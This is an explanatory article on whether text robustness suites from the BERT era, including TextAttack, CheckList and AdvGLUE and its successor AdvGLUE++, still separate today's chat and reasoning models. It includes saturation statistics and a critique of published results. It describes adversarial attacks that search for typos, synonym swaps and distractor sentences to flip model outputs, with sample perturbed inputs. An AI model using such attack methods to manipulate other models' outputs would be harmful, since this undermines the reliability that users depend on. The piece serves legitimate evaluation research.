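# Whether text robustness tests built before large language models still separate today's models

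## What text robustness suites test, and how to tell when one stops separating models

A robustness suite is a library or test set that checks whether a language model still answers correctly after someone deliberately alters its input. These alterations, usually called perturbations, include typos, synonyms, extra sentences, and small edits that reverse the meaning. Researchers built most of the well-known text suites between about 2018 and 2022 for classifiers such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and used them to find many weaknesses in those models.

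Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow written requests, or reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some of these models score very high on some of the old tests. A high score on a test can mean that the weakness it tests for is gone. It can also mean that the test items were in the training data, that the model has found some other way to guess, or that the test is too short to distinguish a good model from a better one. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of what the suites test and some statistics.

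### Training and testing a classifier in the BERT years

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two steps. In pretraining, the model processed about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia and learned to predict a random 15% of the word pieces, most of which the training program had hidden. In fine-tuning, the developers added one new layer to the pretrained network, with one row of weights for each label in a task, and trained the whole network on labelled examples of that task. The new layer produces a number for each label, and a softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities. The resulting fine-tuned classifier can output only the labels of its one task, so a team that wanted to handle five tasks trained five classifiers. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors.

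The tasks mostly came from shared benchmarks. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) collected existing language-understanding tasks and added a hand-written diagnostic set. Two of the tasks matter for nearly everything that follows. SST-2 is sentiment analysis, which here means deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. MultiNLI is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Each task has a large training set (about 67,000 examples for SST-2 and 392,000 for MultiNLI) and a test set from the same source that is kept out of training. The larger BERT model scored 94.9% on SST-2 and 86.7% on MultiNLI. Wang, Singh and colleagues had thought GLUE was beyond the methods of the day, but *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that models saturated it within a year.

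The trouble came from using examples "from the same source". To make natural language inference (NLI) data cheaply, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence, the premise, and asked them to write three more: one that must be true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that must be false (contradiction). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives a typical example, with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailment is that there are at least three people on a loading dock, the neutral sentence is that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of them. Workers in a hurry fall into the habit of making the premise vaguer to get an entailment, adding a purpose to get a neutral sentence, and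 adding a word like "not" or "nobody" to get a contradiction. Some of these habits may go back to a single example in the instructions, where "two dogs" running through a field became "animals outdoors".

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier that never saw the premise, so it had no inference to make. It still scored 67% on SNLI, an older NLI dataset, and about 53% on MultiNLI, while always giving the most common label scores 34 or 35%. The classifier was using shortcuts, which are surface cues that predict a dataset's right answers without requiring the skill the dataset is meant to test. A held-out test set cannot reveal this because the same workers wrote it with the same habits, so it contains the same cues as the training data.

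The same team then split the test items into an easy part, which the premise-blind classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of the three full NLI models they tried, all from just before BERT, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. This comparison probably overstates the role of shortcuts somewhat, since some of the hard items will be difficult for other reasons, but a gap of 20 points is difficult to explain without shortcuts.

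Another early result came from reading comprehension, where a system answers a question about a paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added to the paragraph one sentence that shared many words with the question but did not answer it. A person ignores such a sentence. Across 16 systems, the average F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, fell from 75% to 36%, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Jia and Liang concluded that the systems were too stable, because they kept treating a sentence as the answer if it had the right words in it. This is the opposite of the usual worry that models are too sensitive to noise.

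### Four edits to one sentence

Suites differ mainly in which edits they make and what counts as a correct response from the model afterwards. Here is one short film review with each of the four most common edits applied.

| Edit | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Perfect performance by the actor | Positive |
| Typo | Perfcet performance by the actor | Positive |
| Synonym swap | Spotless performance by the actor | Positive |
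| Added distractor | Perfect performance by the actor. The weather outside was terrible. | Positive |
| Label-changing minimal edit | Far from perfect performance by the actor | Negative |

The synonym swap is a real example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020); the other edits are invented here to match. A BERT-based sentiment classifier labeled the original review positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it labeled the review negative with complete confidence.

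The typo, the synonym and the distractor are label-preserving perturbations: they leave the correct answer unchanged, and a robust model should not move. The minimal edit is there for the opposite reason. A classifier that has learned "perfect means positive" will sail through the typo and the bad weather and then get "far from perfect" wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, argue in their survey that the two sorts of test complement each other. They also give a definition of robust accuracy that covers both. If $x'$ is an altered input, $y'$ its correct label after the alteration and $f$ the model, then robust accuracy is

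$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim \mathcal{D}'}\left[f(x')=y'\right],$$

the share of altered items that the model gets right. Everything interesting is in the choice of $\mathcal{D}'$, the collection of altered items, and in whether $y'$ really is the correct label.

Some suites group related items and score the group. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) counts a model as consistent on a set of neighbouring items only if it gets every item right. This is much stricter than average accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy on each item and independent errors would be consistent on only 59% of sets of five.

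### Libraries and fixed sets

Five libraries from these years come up again and again:

- Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, which fills in sentence templates and perturbs existing text to test one linguistic skill at a time.
- TextAttack, from Morris and colleagues, collects 16 published attacks, programs that search for an edit that makes a given model answer wrongly.
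- Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TextFlint*, offer 20 general and 60 task-specific transformations, plus 6,903 ready-made test sets derived from 24 older datasets.
- Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, put four styles of testing behind one interface: subgroups of a dataset (short reviews only, say), transformations, attacks and existing evaluation sets.
- Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021), in *NL-Augmenter*, collected 117 transformations and 23 filters from researchers who contributed code in return for co-authorship.

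These tools exposed large failures at the time. Gui and colleagues ran 95 models and systems through more than 67,000 evaluations and found that BERT's accuracy fell by over 50% on some tasks, including NLI. Morris and colleagues used TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack that produced "spotless", to cut a small pre-BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 77% to 2%.

A library produces new test items when given a new dataset or random seed, while a challenge set is a fixed collection of items that people wrote or selected to defeat models that rely on shortcuts. HANS, Adversarial NLI and AdvGLUE are fixed sets, the last made up of GLUE items altered by adversarial attacks. The distinction is a bit blurry in practice, because TextFlint, a library, also distributes finished test sets, and CheckList's developers released the tests they ran.

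Whether a suite is a fixed set of items or a library that generates them affects any claim that it has stopped separating models. A fixed set gives every model the same items, so scores from 2020 and 2026 are comparable if the scoring is the same. But those items stay online for years and can end up in training data (contamination). A library can generate new items on demand, although usually from old, public source texts. However, two papers that both report "accuracy under TextAttack" may have used different attacks, source items and limits on how much the text may change. A claim that models have reached the ceiling therefore has to be about a particular attack on a particular dataset, rather than TextAttack as a whole.

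A transformation such as a typo needs no access to the model, but Gui and colleagues note that the attacks in TextFlint need the model's prediction scores. These attacks try edits and keep those that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. A fine-tuned classifier outputs these scores, but a chat model that returns only text does not. Researchers therefore often run the attack on a surrogate model, typically a BERT-like classifier, and then test the model they care about on the resulting items.

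### When a gap between two scores is real

Discriminative power is a test's ability to show differences between models that are larger than its measurement error. The error in question comes from the finite length of the test, since a different sample of items of the same kind would have produced slightly different scores. If two models get proportions $s_1$ and $s_2$ right on $n$ items, the standard error of the difference is approximately

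$$SE_\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n}+\frac{s_2(1-s_2)}{n}}.$$

By the usual convention, a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors counts as statistically significant.

If two hypothetical models score 95% and 90% on a test of 78 items, the gap is only about four items. The standard error of the difference is 4.2 percentage points, so the gap is about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. On a test of 576 items, the standard error drops to about 1.5 points and the same 5-point gap is about 3.2 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. Some tasks in AdvGLUE's public portion have only about 78 items.

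The formula treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples, but both models answer the same items and tend to miss some of the same ones. A paired test, which looks only at items where exactly one of the models is right, can therefore often detect smaller gaps. It doesn't help enough on the short test here. If the weaker model misses every item the stronger one misses, plus four more, the split is four to zero, and equally good models would still produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight.

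Gaps between models also shrink as scores rise. Separating 99% from 98% takes about 1,100 items by the formula above. An unchanged suite can therefore stop separating models just because their scores have risen to a range where it has too few items.

### An index of saturation

A test is saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level seen on it. If they are indistinguishable but score well below any plausible ceiling, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this stagnation. A stagnant test may separate models again when a new kind of model arrives. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which models scored similarly until an architectural advance spread them out again.

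Their index of saturation compares the best model on a leaderboard with the $k$-th best, where $k$ is normally 5:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_k}{SE_\Delta},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

$R$ is the gap divided by its standard error. $S$ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the gap shrinks to zero. Akhtar and colleagues label values of $S$ under 0.01 as very low saturation, up to 0.3 as low, up to 0.7 as moderate, up to 0.9 as high, and higher values as very high.

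The standard error is unusual in that it uses an "effective" number of items, $n^{0.5}$, in place of the actual number $n$. The benchmarks in the sample range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the true $n$ the largest would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated. The square root reduces this effect, but it also means that $R$ is not a number of standard errors in the ordinary sense. If the invented scores of 95% and 90% are first and fifth place on 576 items, the effective size is 24 and the standard error grows to 7.6 points. $R$ is then about 0.66 and $S$ about 0.65, which counts as moderate saturation, although the gap is 3.2 ordinary standard errors.

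The study's five benchmark case studies show how much this matters. The table compares the published values with the same gap in ordinary standard errors, recomputed using the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | $R$ | $S$ | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
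| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

The top five models are tied on MATH-500 and LiveBench under both calculations. On LiveCodeBench, the index gives high saturation, but the ordinary standard error would separate first place from fifth. Akhtar and colleagues write that the spread on TruthfulQA exceeds the evaluation uncertainty. The spread does exceed the ordinary standard error, but not the one in their index. It seems best to use $S$ to rank benchmarks by how compressed their top scores are, and the ordinary standard error to judge whether two particular models differ.

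LiveBench shows another limit of the index. It has the highest index of the five, with top scores around 79%, while MATH-500's top scores are around 99%. By the definitions above, LiveBench is stagnant and MATH-500 is saturated. Distinguishing the two requires looking at the scores themselves, because the index uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

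Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them from 61 model cards and technical reports that large developers published between 2022 and 2025. A team of 23 researchers annotated each benchmark for properties that might affect how quickly it saturates, such as its age, its size, who wrote the items and whether the test set is public. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the benchmarks, and very high for 14 of those. The sample includes Adversarial NLI, GLUE and GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE. It includes none of the five libraries, which makes sense because a library has no single leaderboard.

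In a regression on all the properties together, age and test size were the steadiest predictors of saturation, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Keeping the test set private and asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice are popular safeguards, but neither made a visible difference. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Citation counts no longer predicted saturation once the analysis included age. Items written by experts seemed to resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones of a comparable age.

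Some of this is weaker than it sounds. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, and that trend is not statistically significant on its own. The effect of test size is partly arithmetic, since the number of items enters the index through the standard error: hold the scores fixed, add items, and $S$ goes down. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, which is far too few to show that secrecy does nothing. (It may well do little. Four cases can't settle it.)

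The categories also depend on the square root applied to test size. When Akhtar and colleagues changed the exponent from 0.5 to 1, so that every item counted in full, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. With an exponent of 0, which ignores test size, 23% did. The order of the benchmarks barely changed (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88), and most moves were to a neighbouring category. But the figure of 29 out of 60 is a count based on these categories, so it depends on the exponent. In an extreme case, the invented pair of scores on 576 items, $S$ is 0.98 with an exponent of 0, 0.65 with 0.5 and practically zero with 1.

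### Looking at single items

An index based on total scores treats every item alike. Item response theory, a statistical framework from educational testing, asks instead how much each item contributes. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, used it to find out which language datasets could still separate strong models. In their version the probability $P$ that a given model gets a given item right is

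$$P=\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,\sigma\bigl(\alpha(\theta-\beta)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $\theta$ is a single number for the model's ability. Each item has three parameters. Difficulty, $\beta$, is where on the ability scale the curve climbs, and discrimination, $\alpha$, is how steeply it climbs there. The guessing parameter, $\gamma$, is the lowest chance of a correct answer, which is about a third for an NLI item with three labels because a model can guess at random. A fitting procedure estimates all these numbers together from a large grid of right and wrong answers.

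How well an item separates the best models depends on the slope of its curve at their level of ability. For an invented item with $\gamma=1/3$, $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0$, models of ability 0 have a 67% chance of a right answer and the slope is 0.33, so a slightly better model does noticeably better. For models of ability 3, the chance is 99.8% and the slope is about 0.003, a hundred times smaller, so the item gives almost no information about differences among them. An item that is far too hard is just as useless, because the curve is also nearly flat when ability is far below the item's difficulty. Vania and colleagues call the slope at the ability of the best model in the study the item's locally estimated headroom.

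They fitted the model to the answers that 18 models, from the BERT family and its relatives, gave on 29 English datasets. The method needs weak models as well as strong ones, so they included 12 small models and tested all 18 at five stages of training, which produced 90 sets of answers. The datasets with the most headroom were Quoref (questions about who or what a passage refers to), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and MC-TACO (common sense about time). The NLI datasets SNLI, MultiNLI and CommitmentBank were largely saturated. Adversarial NLI had many difficult items, and RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, got only 50.8% on it.

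Across the 22 datasets with a human score, the gap between the best model and human performance correlated only weakly with headroom (0.21), even though people often use that gap to judge how much longer a benchmark will be useful. A dataset can leave plenty of room below the human score and still be bad at ranking models, for instance because many of its items are too hard for all of them. In NewsQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, about 16% of the items were too hard for every model in the study.

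The ranking reflects the models of 2021. Vania and colleagues checked whether headroom estimated from weaker models predicts headroom for stronger ones. They left out the four best models and refitted, and the two sets of estimates agreed closely (a correlation of 0.955). That supports such predictions for one step up in ability, from BERT to RoBERTa. The step from RoBERTa to a reasoning model is much larger, and the single ability scale may not cover it. The method would still work on today's models, but it needs every model's answer to each item, and published leaderboards usually give only totals.

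### How a suite stops working

The simplest way for a test to stop separating models is for their scores to reach its ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid and the best models all score nearly perfectly, they may simply have mastered the task. A robustness test at its ceiling can still catch a weak or badly trained model, but it can no longer rank the best models.

Disputed labels are harder to account for, because they lower the highest score a correct model can get by an unknown amount. If one label in ten is wrong, a flawless model scores 90%, and a model that scores 95% has reproduced at least half of the mistakes. Automatically edited items are especially prone to wrong or disputed labels. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites a check of several perturbation methods that were supposed to preserve the label. In a significant portion of the altered items, the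 label had changed or human raters disagreed about it. Makers of the libraries knew about this risk. Gui and colleagues had people rate each TextFlint transformation for plausibility and grammar, although a plausible, grammatical sentence can still have a new meaning. Dhole and colleagues explicitly dropped the requirement of strict equivalence and let contributors tag transformations that might alter the meaning.

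Items can also become a poor test because an attack finds the blind spots of one network, and other models may not share them. "Spotless performance by the actor" is hard only for a classifier that has learned something odd about the word "spotless", and trivial for nearly any other reader. The surrogate model, which the attack was run against, does terribly on such items because they were chosen for its failures. Another model's score depends on how many of those blind spots it shares, which is not quite the same as how robust it is. Kiela and colleagues worried about this when they planned a new round of Adversarial NLI, and had annotators write against two models with different architectures so that the items would not follow the quirks of one.

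Finally, the score may measure something other than robustness. A program that answers "positive" to everything gets a perfect score on any test that only checks whether the answer stays the same after a typo, a synonym or a distractor is introduced. With instruction-tuned models, the scoring program also has to find a label in free text, and it can count a correct answer as an error if the format is unexpected.

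CheckList shows that tests and models could be mismatched well before chat models. Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers on neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." Three commercial systems each failed at most 7.6% of them, while BERT failed 94.6% and RoBERTa 81.8%. But the researchers had fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, which has no neutral label, and counted an answer as neutral only if the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds. The missing label probably explains most of the gap.

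## AdvGLUE and its successor AdvGLUE++

Most items in AdvGLUE, a challenge set made from GLUE, come from programs that searched for edits that would fool BERT and related models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Adversarial GLUE*, 2021) built it because researchers were testing models with different attacks on different data, and many attacks produced sentences whose labels were no longer right. Other teams have since run it on chat models up to early 2025. In 2023, some of AdvGLUE's creators added a successor, AdvGLUE++, which uses attacks on newer models.

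### Fourteen attacks and a filter

The set covers five GLUE tasks: SST-2, MultiNLI, QQP (deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing), QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and RTE (a small inference dataset with only two labels, entailment and no entailment). Wang and colleagues started from GLUE's development data, labelled items kept apart from the training set, and sampled 1,000 of them from each of the larger tasks.

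AdvGLUE uses 14 methods. Five change words: TextBugger introduces typos, TextFooler swaps in near-synonyms, BERT-ATTACK uses words that BERT itself would predict in that position, SememePSO takes substitutes from a database of word meanings, and CompAttack combines these approaches. Another five work on whole sentences, three by rephrasing them and two by adding irrelevant text such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". The last four are collections of items that people wrote or built from templates, including Adversarial NLI and the distractor sentences of Jia and Liang.

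The word-level attacks search for changes that fool a surrogate model, starting with the words that most affect its prediction. In one SST-2 review, a film's primitive force "seems to bubble up from the vast collective memory of the combatants". CompAttack changed "bubble" to "bybble", a typo that would barely slow a human reader, and the predicted sentiment went from positive to negative.

The surrogates were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, all fine-tuned on GLUE. Wang and colleagues kept an item only if it also fooled the two surrogates it was not made for, and discarded word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining item, which stayed in the set if at least four of them chose its original label.

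TextFooler flipped the surrogates' answers on 95% of the SST-2 sentences they had got right, but only 9% were left after filtering. The paper's abstract attributes a loss of around 90% to changed meanings and confused annotators. However, its breakdown shows that 60–80% of the items were removed before they reached annotators, because they did not fool the other surrogates or changed too many words. Annotators rejected somewhere between 50% and 70% of the remaining items, which is still a very high rate for edits that are supposed to preserve the label.

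Wang and colleagues did not apply this filter to the distractors or the human-written items because they considered both valid by construction. These items make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test items, or about 35%.

The test set is hidden, so a team has to upload its model to a server to get a score. This protects the items from leaking into training data but excludes anyone who can only use a model through a chat window. Only the development set, built from about a tenth of the source material, is public.

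### Scores at release

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5-large | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 |

In 2021 AdvGLUE separated models well. The six models' scores span 27 points, compared with about 7 on GLUE, and the ranking differs, with ELECTRA first on GLUE but fifth on AdvGLUE. Only the top two are too close to rank. Their gap of 1.6 points is about 1.3 standard errors, taking into account that the score is an average over tasks of unequal size.

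BERT scored below random guessing on every task, but the items were chosen because the surrogate models, a BERT and two kinds of RoBERTa, got them wrong. (The BERT in the table was fine-tuned separately, from a different random seed.) ELECTRA's result is more informative because ELECTRA was not a surrogate. It scored only 23% on RTE, where guessing gives about 50%. The weaknesses were therefore shared at least among models of this general type trained on the same GLUE data.

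Special training against attacks helped little. The best such method, SMART, raised RoBERTa's average from 50.2 to 53.7, but the same method lowered BERT's.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

In February 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues, a team led by a different Wang, published the first results for ChatGPT in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*. They had no access to the hidden test set and no programming interface for ChatGPT. They used the public development set, which in their version has 576 items: 148 each for SST-2 and QNLI, 121 for MultiNLI, 81 for RTE and 78 for QQP. They gave the models instructions but no training on the tasks.

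ChatGPT got 60% right on SST-2, 82% on QQP, 68% on MultiNLI, 66% on QNLI and 75% on RTE, for a total of 393 of the 576 items, or 68%. OpenAI's slightly older text-davinci-003 got 328, or 57%. The gap is about four standard errors, so the set was large enough to distinguish the two models overall. It was often too small to distinguish them on a single task, such as QNLI, where they differed by only six items.

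The study's results for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and BLOOM (176 billion) look suspicious because the two models have identical error rates on each of the five tasks, including exactly 50% on QNLI. The most likely explanation is that both models gave one fixed answer regardless of the input. If so, their scores depend on the mix of labels and don't measure robustness.

This study also has no scores on the original, unaltered sentences. If ChatGPT misjudges a review with a typo in it, it may have misjudged the clean version as well. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2023), which shares its first author with AdvGLUE, reported both kinds of score. It tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the hidden test set and on the GLUE items that set came from. The table shows accuracy with the paper's basic prompt.

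| Task | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, altered | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 84.2 | 62.6 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| QQP | 85.4 | 82.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| MultiNLI | 68.1 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 70.0 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 72.9 | 53.0 | 81.2 | 68.0 |
| QNLI | 78.3 | 67.0 | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| RTE | 85.9 | 81.9 | 94.4 | 88.8 |
| Average | 79.1 | 67.4 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

The best fine-tuned classifier on the AdvGLUE leaderboard at the time averaged 65.8% on the altered items and 92.7% on the unaltered ones. GPT-4 did worse than the classifier on the unaltered items but much better on the altered ones. GPT-3.5 beat the classifier only slightly on the altered items.

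More than half of GPT-4's errors on the altered items may have little to do with the attacks. It missed 21.8% of those items, but it also missed 12.4% of the originals. The attacks lowered its accuracy by 17 points on SST-2 and made no difference on QQP.

The original sentences behind AdvGLUE are also an unrepresentative sample. Elsewhere in DecodingTrust, GPT-4 scored 94.4% on all 872 development sentences of SST-2, compared with 87.4% on the ones used to build AdvGLUE. GPT-3.5 shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Differences in the prompts may explain some of this, but one would expect a gap anyway, because a program can most easily flip a classifier's verdict on a review that was already borderline. AdvGLUE therefore contains many lukewarm film reviews, on which reasonable readers disagree.

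Some of the remaining errors are replies outside the allowed options. GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that the sentence was jumbled or made no sense, and GPT-4 sometimes called a review neutral. With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 gave such replies on 2.1% of altered items and GPT-4 on 0.2%. When Wang and colleagues warned GPT-3.5 in the prompt that an adversary might have tampered with the text, its rate rose to 9.8% and its average accuracy fell by three percentage points.

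### Later versions of the same models

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) conclude that upgrading a model does not consistently make it more robust. A consistent gain would be expected if robustness improved as a by-product of general progress. They tested three dated versions of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4 and three of GPT-4o, and later added Llama and Qwen models up to Qwen3. The prompts contained an altered question taken from AdvGLUE, an altered task description, or both.

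The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worst, but its accuracy even on clean SST-2 film reviews was 18.9%, against 87.4% for the version before it, which is too low for a model of that class to have simply misread the reviews. Liu and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that this version often did not follow the required answer format. They had limited each answer to a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, so any reply that did not begin with the label counted as wrong.

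The same problem affects much of the study. One of QNLI's labels, "not_entailment", takes five tokens in the Llama models, so a one-token answer can't contain it. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scores only 1.9% on RTE and 5.3% on QNLI, both of which have two labels.

GPT-4's results show why it matters to look at the clean score first. With a few worked examples in the prompt, its four versions scored 87%, 84%, 86% and 69% on clean MultiNLI questions. After an attack on the task description, they scored 88%, 83%, 85% and 65%. The April 2024 version scored 17 points below its predecessor on the clean questions and 20 points below it after the attack. A developer who relied on that prompt would want to know about the drop, but it is mainly a change in how the model responds to the prompt, not a loss of robustness.

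On AdvGLUE questions, Liu and colleagues report that Qwen models did worse on altered versions than on clean ones in 12 of 20 cases for the smallest models, 9 of 15 for the middle size and 8 of 15 for the largest. They take this as a sign of vulnerability because each count is more than half. But the total, 29 of 50, is close to the 25 expected by chance. Either AdvGLUE's edits have little effect on these models or the format errors hide the effect.

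### Why an attack on one model can miss another

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools models other than the one it was made against. There is no general reason to expect this, because replacing "perfect" with "spotless" or introducing the misspelling "bybble" exploits a quirk that other models may not share.

AdvGLUE kept only items that fooled all three surrogate models, which favours items that transfer to other models. But the surrogates are closely related and were fine-tuned on the same data, so their shared failures are weak evidence of how a much larger model that has never been fine-tuned on GLUE's labels would behave. Such a model may have other weaknesses that a search against BERT could not find.

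The results by attack type fit this account reasonably well. Typos from TextBugger were the most effective of the automatic attacks on the surrogates, after filtering. BERT-large got 32% of the typo items right and DeBERTa 75%, and in DecodingTrust GPT-4 missed only 9%. The added distractors, which needed no surrogate, kept more of their force: GPT-4 missed 33% to 37% of them. However, GPT-4 has also seen a great many typos on the web, so it may simply read them better than BERT does. These scores cannot separate the two explanations. (DecodingTrust calls its error figures attack success rates, but they count every wrong answer, including those the model would have given without an attack.)

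### Attacking newer models

Wang and colleagues made AdvGLUE++ to find out whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were robust or the attacks were merely out of date. They ran word-level attacks on the same five tasks against three open chat models from 2023: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. They used the attacks from AdvGLUE but replaced CompAttack with SemAttack. Because a chat model has no layer of label scores for an attack to lower, the new attacks used the probability that the model gives to each candidate label as the next words after the prompt.

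The result is a much larger set, with 38,054 items. GPT-4's accuracy on it, again with the basic prompt, was as follows.

| Task | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ from Alpaca | AdvGLUE++ from Vicuna | AdvGLUE++ from StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.9 | 77.2 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 23.1 | 68.8 | 51.0 |
| MultiNLI | 70.0 | 65.7 | 47.4 | 71.4 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 68.0 | 61.7 | 31.5 | 61.9 |
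| QNLI | 80.2 | 57.5 | 76.4 | 65.4 |
| RTE | 88.8 | 48.6 | 45.3 | 51.8 |
| Average | 78.2 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67.4% to between 49.2% and 59.7%. DecodingTrust concludes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 remain vulnerable to strong attacks, and that attacks on Alpaca transfer best. The second conclusion depends on how the results are averaged. Attacks on Alpaca transfer best when measured by accuracy over the items, but attacks on Vicuna have the higher average success rate over attacks, at 47% compared with Alpaca's 41% when the target is GPT-4.

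Some of the most striking figures are also based on very few items. DecodingTrust highlights a 100% success rate for BERT-ATTACK against GPT-3.5 on one half of MultiNLI, with Vicuna as the surrogate. Neighbouring figures in the same row are 76.92%, 88.24% and 81.82%, which are exactly 10 out of 13, 15 out of 17 and 9 out of 11. The 100% is probably based on a similar number of items.

A bigger difficulty is that AdvGLUE++ uses newer surrogate models than AdvGLUE, and DecodingTrust's main text describes no human filtering of the new items. For AdvGLUE, annotators threw out at least half of the items they reviewed. If similar items stayed in AdvGLUE++, a model loses points for reading them correctly.

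I expect that a check by hand would find the most wrong labels in QQP. One AdvGLUE item originally asked which people you have never met "have influenced your life the most". SememePSO changed "influenced" to "infected", but the pair is still labeled as having the same meaning as a question about who had the greatest influence on your life. That item passed the human filter. Without a filter there will be many worse ones, since changing one word in one of two questions can easily make their meanings differ. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored under 25% on the QQP items from Alpaca, far below chance. Both models otherwise handle QQP well, so they are unlikely to have been fooled that often, and wrong labels would explain at least part of the result.

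On SST-2, where one odd word rarely reverses a whole review, GPT-4 did better on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE.

### Sixteen models in 2025

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, April 2025) reports results for 16 models on both AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. The platform it describes runs a model through about 40 safety and security tests. Its AdvGLUE test uses 576 items, the same number as the ChatGPT study. The table gives some of the results; the totals and the AdvGLUE++ averages are recomputed from the published percentages for each task.

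| Model | AdvGLUE, correct of 576 | AdvGLUE, % | MultiNLI part, % | SST-2 part, % | AdvGLUE++, average % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 434 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 63.5 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 427 | 74.1 | 77.7 | 67.6 | 55.8 |
| Grok 3 | 426 | 74.0 | 53.7 | 79.7 | 55.2 |
| Fanar-7B | 406 | 70.5 | 57.0 | 62.8 | 48.9 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 402 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 66.2 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 382 | 66.3 | 56.2 | 53.4 | 46.6 |
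| R1-Qwen2.5-14B | 43 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 5.7 |

The last row shows a Qwen model that developers trained further on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. It got none of the 148 SST-2 reviews right, and a similar 7-billion-parameter model got 2.7% right. Deniz and colleagues conclude that this kind of training damages robustness.

Failed answer extraction is a much better explanation. SST-2 has two labels, in nearly equal numbers here, so a model that always outputs "positive" gets about half the items right. To score zero, a model would have to recognise the sentiment of every review and output the opposite label. According to its documentation, aiXamine parses each response for a label and then computes the share of all labels that are correct. A reasoning model writes a lot of text before its answer, and if aiXamine finds no label in the response, the model gets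 no credit for that item.

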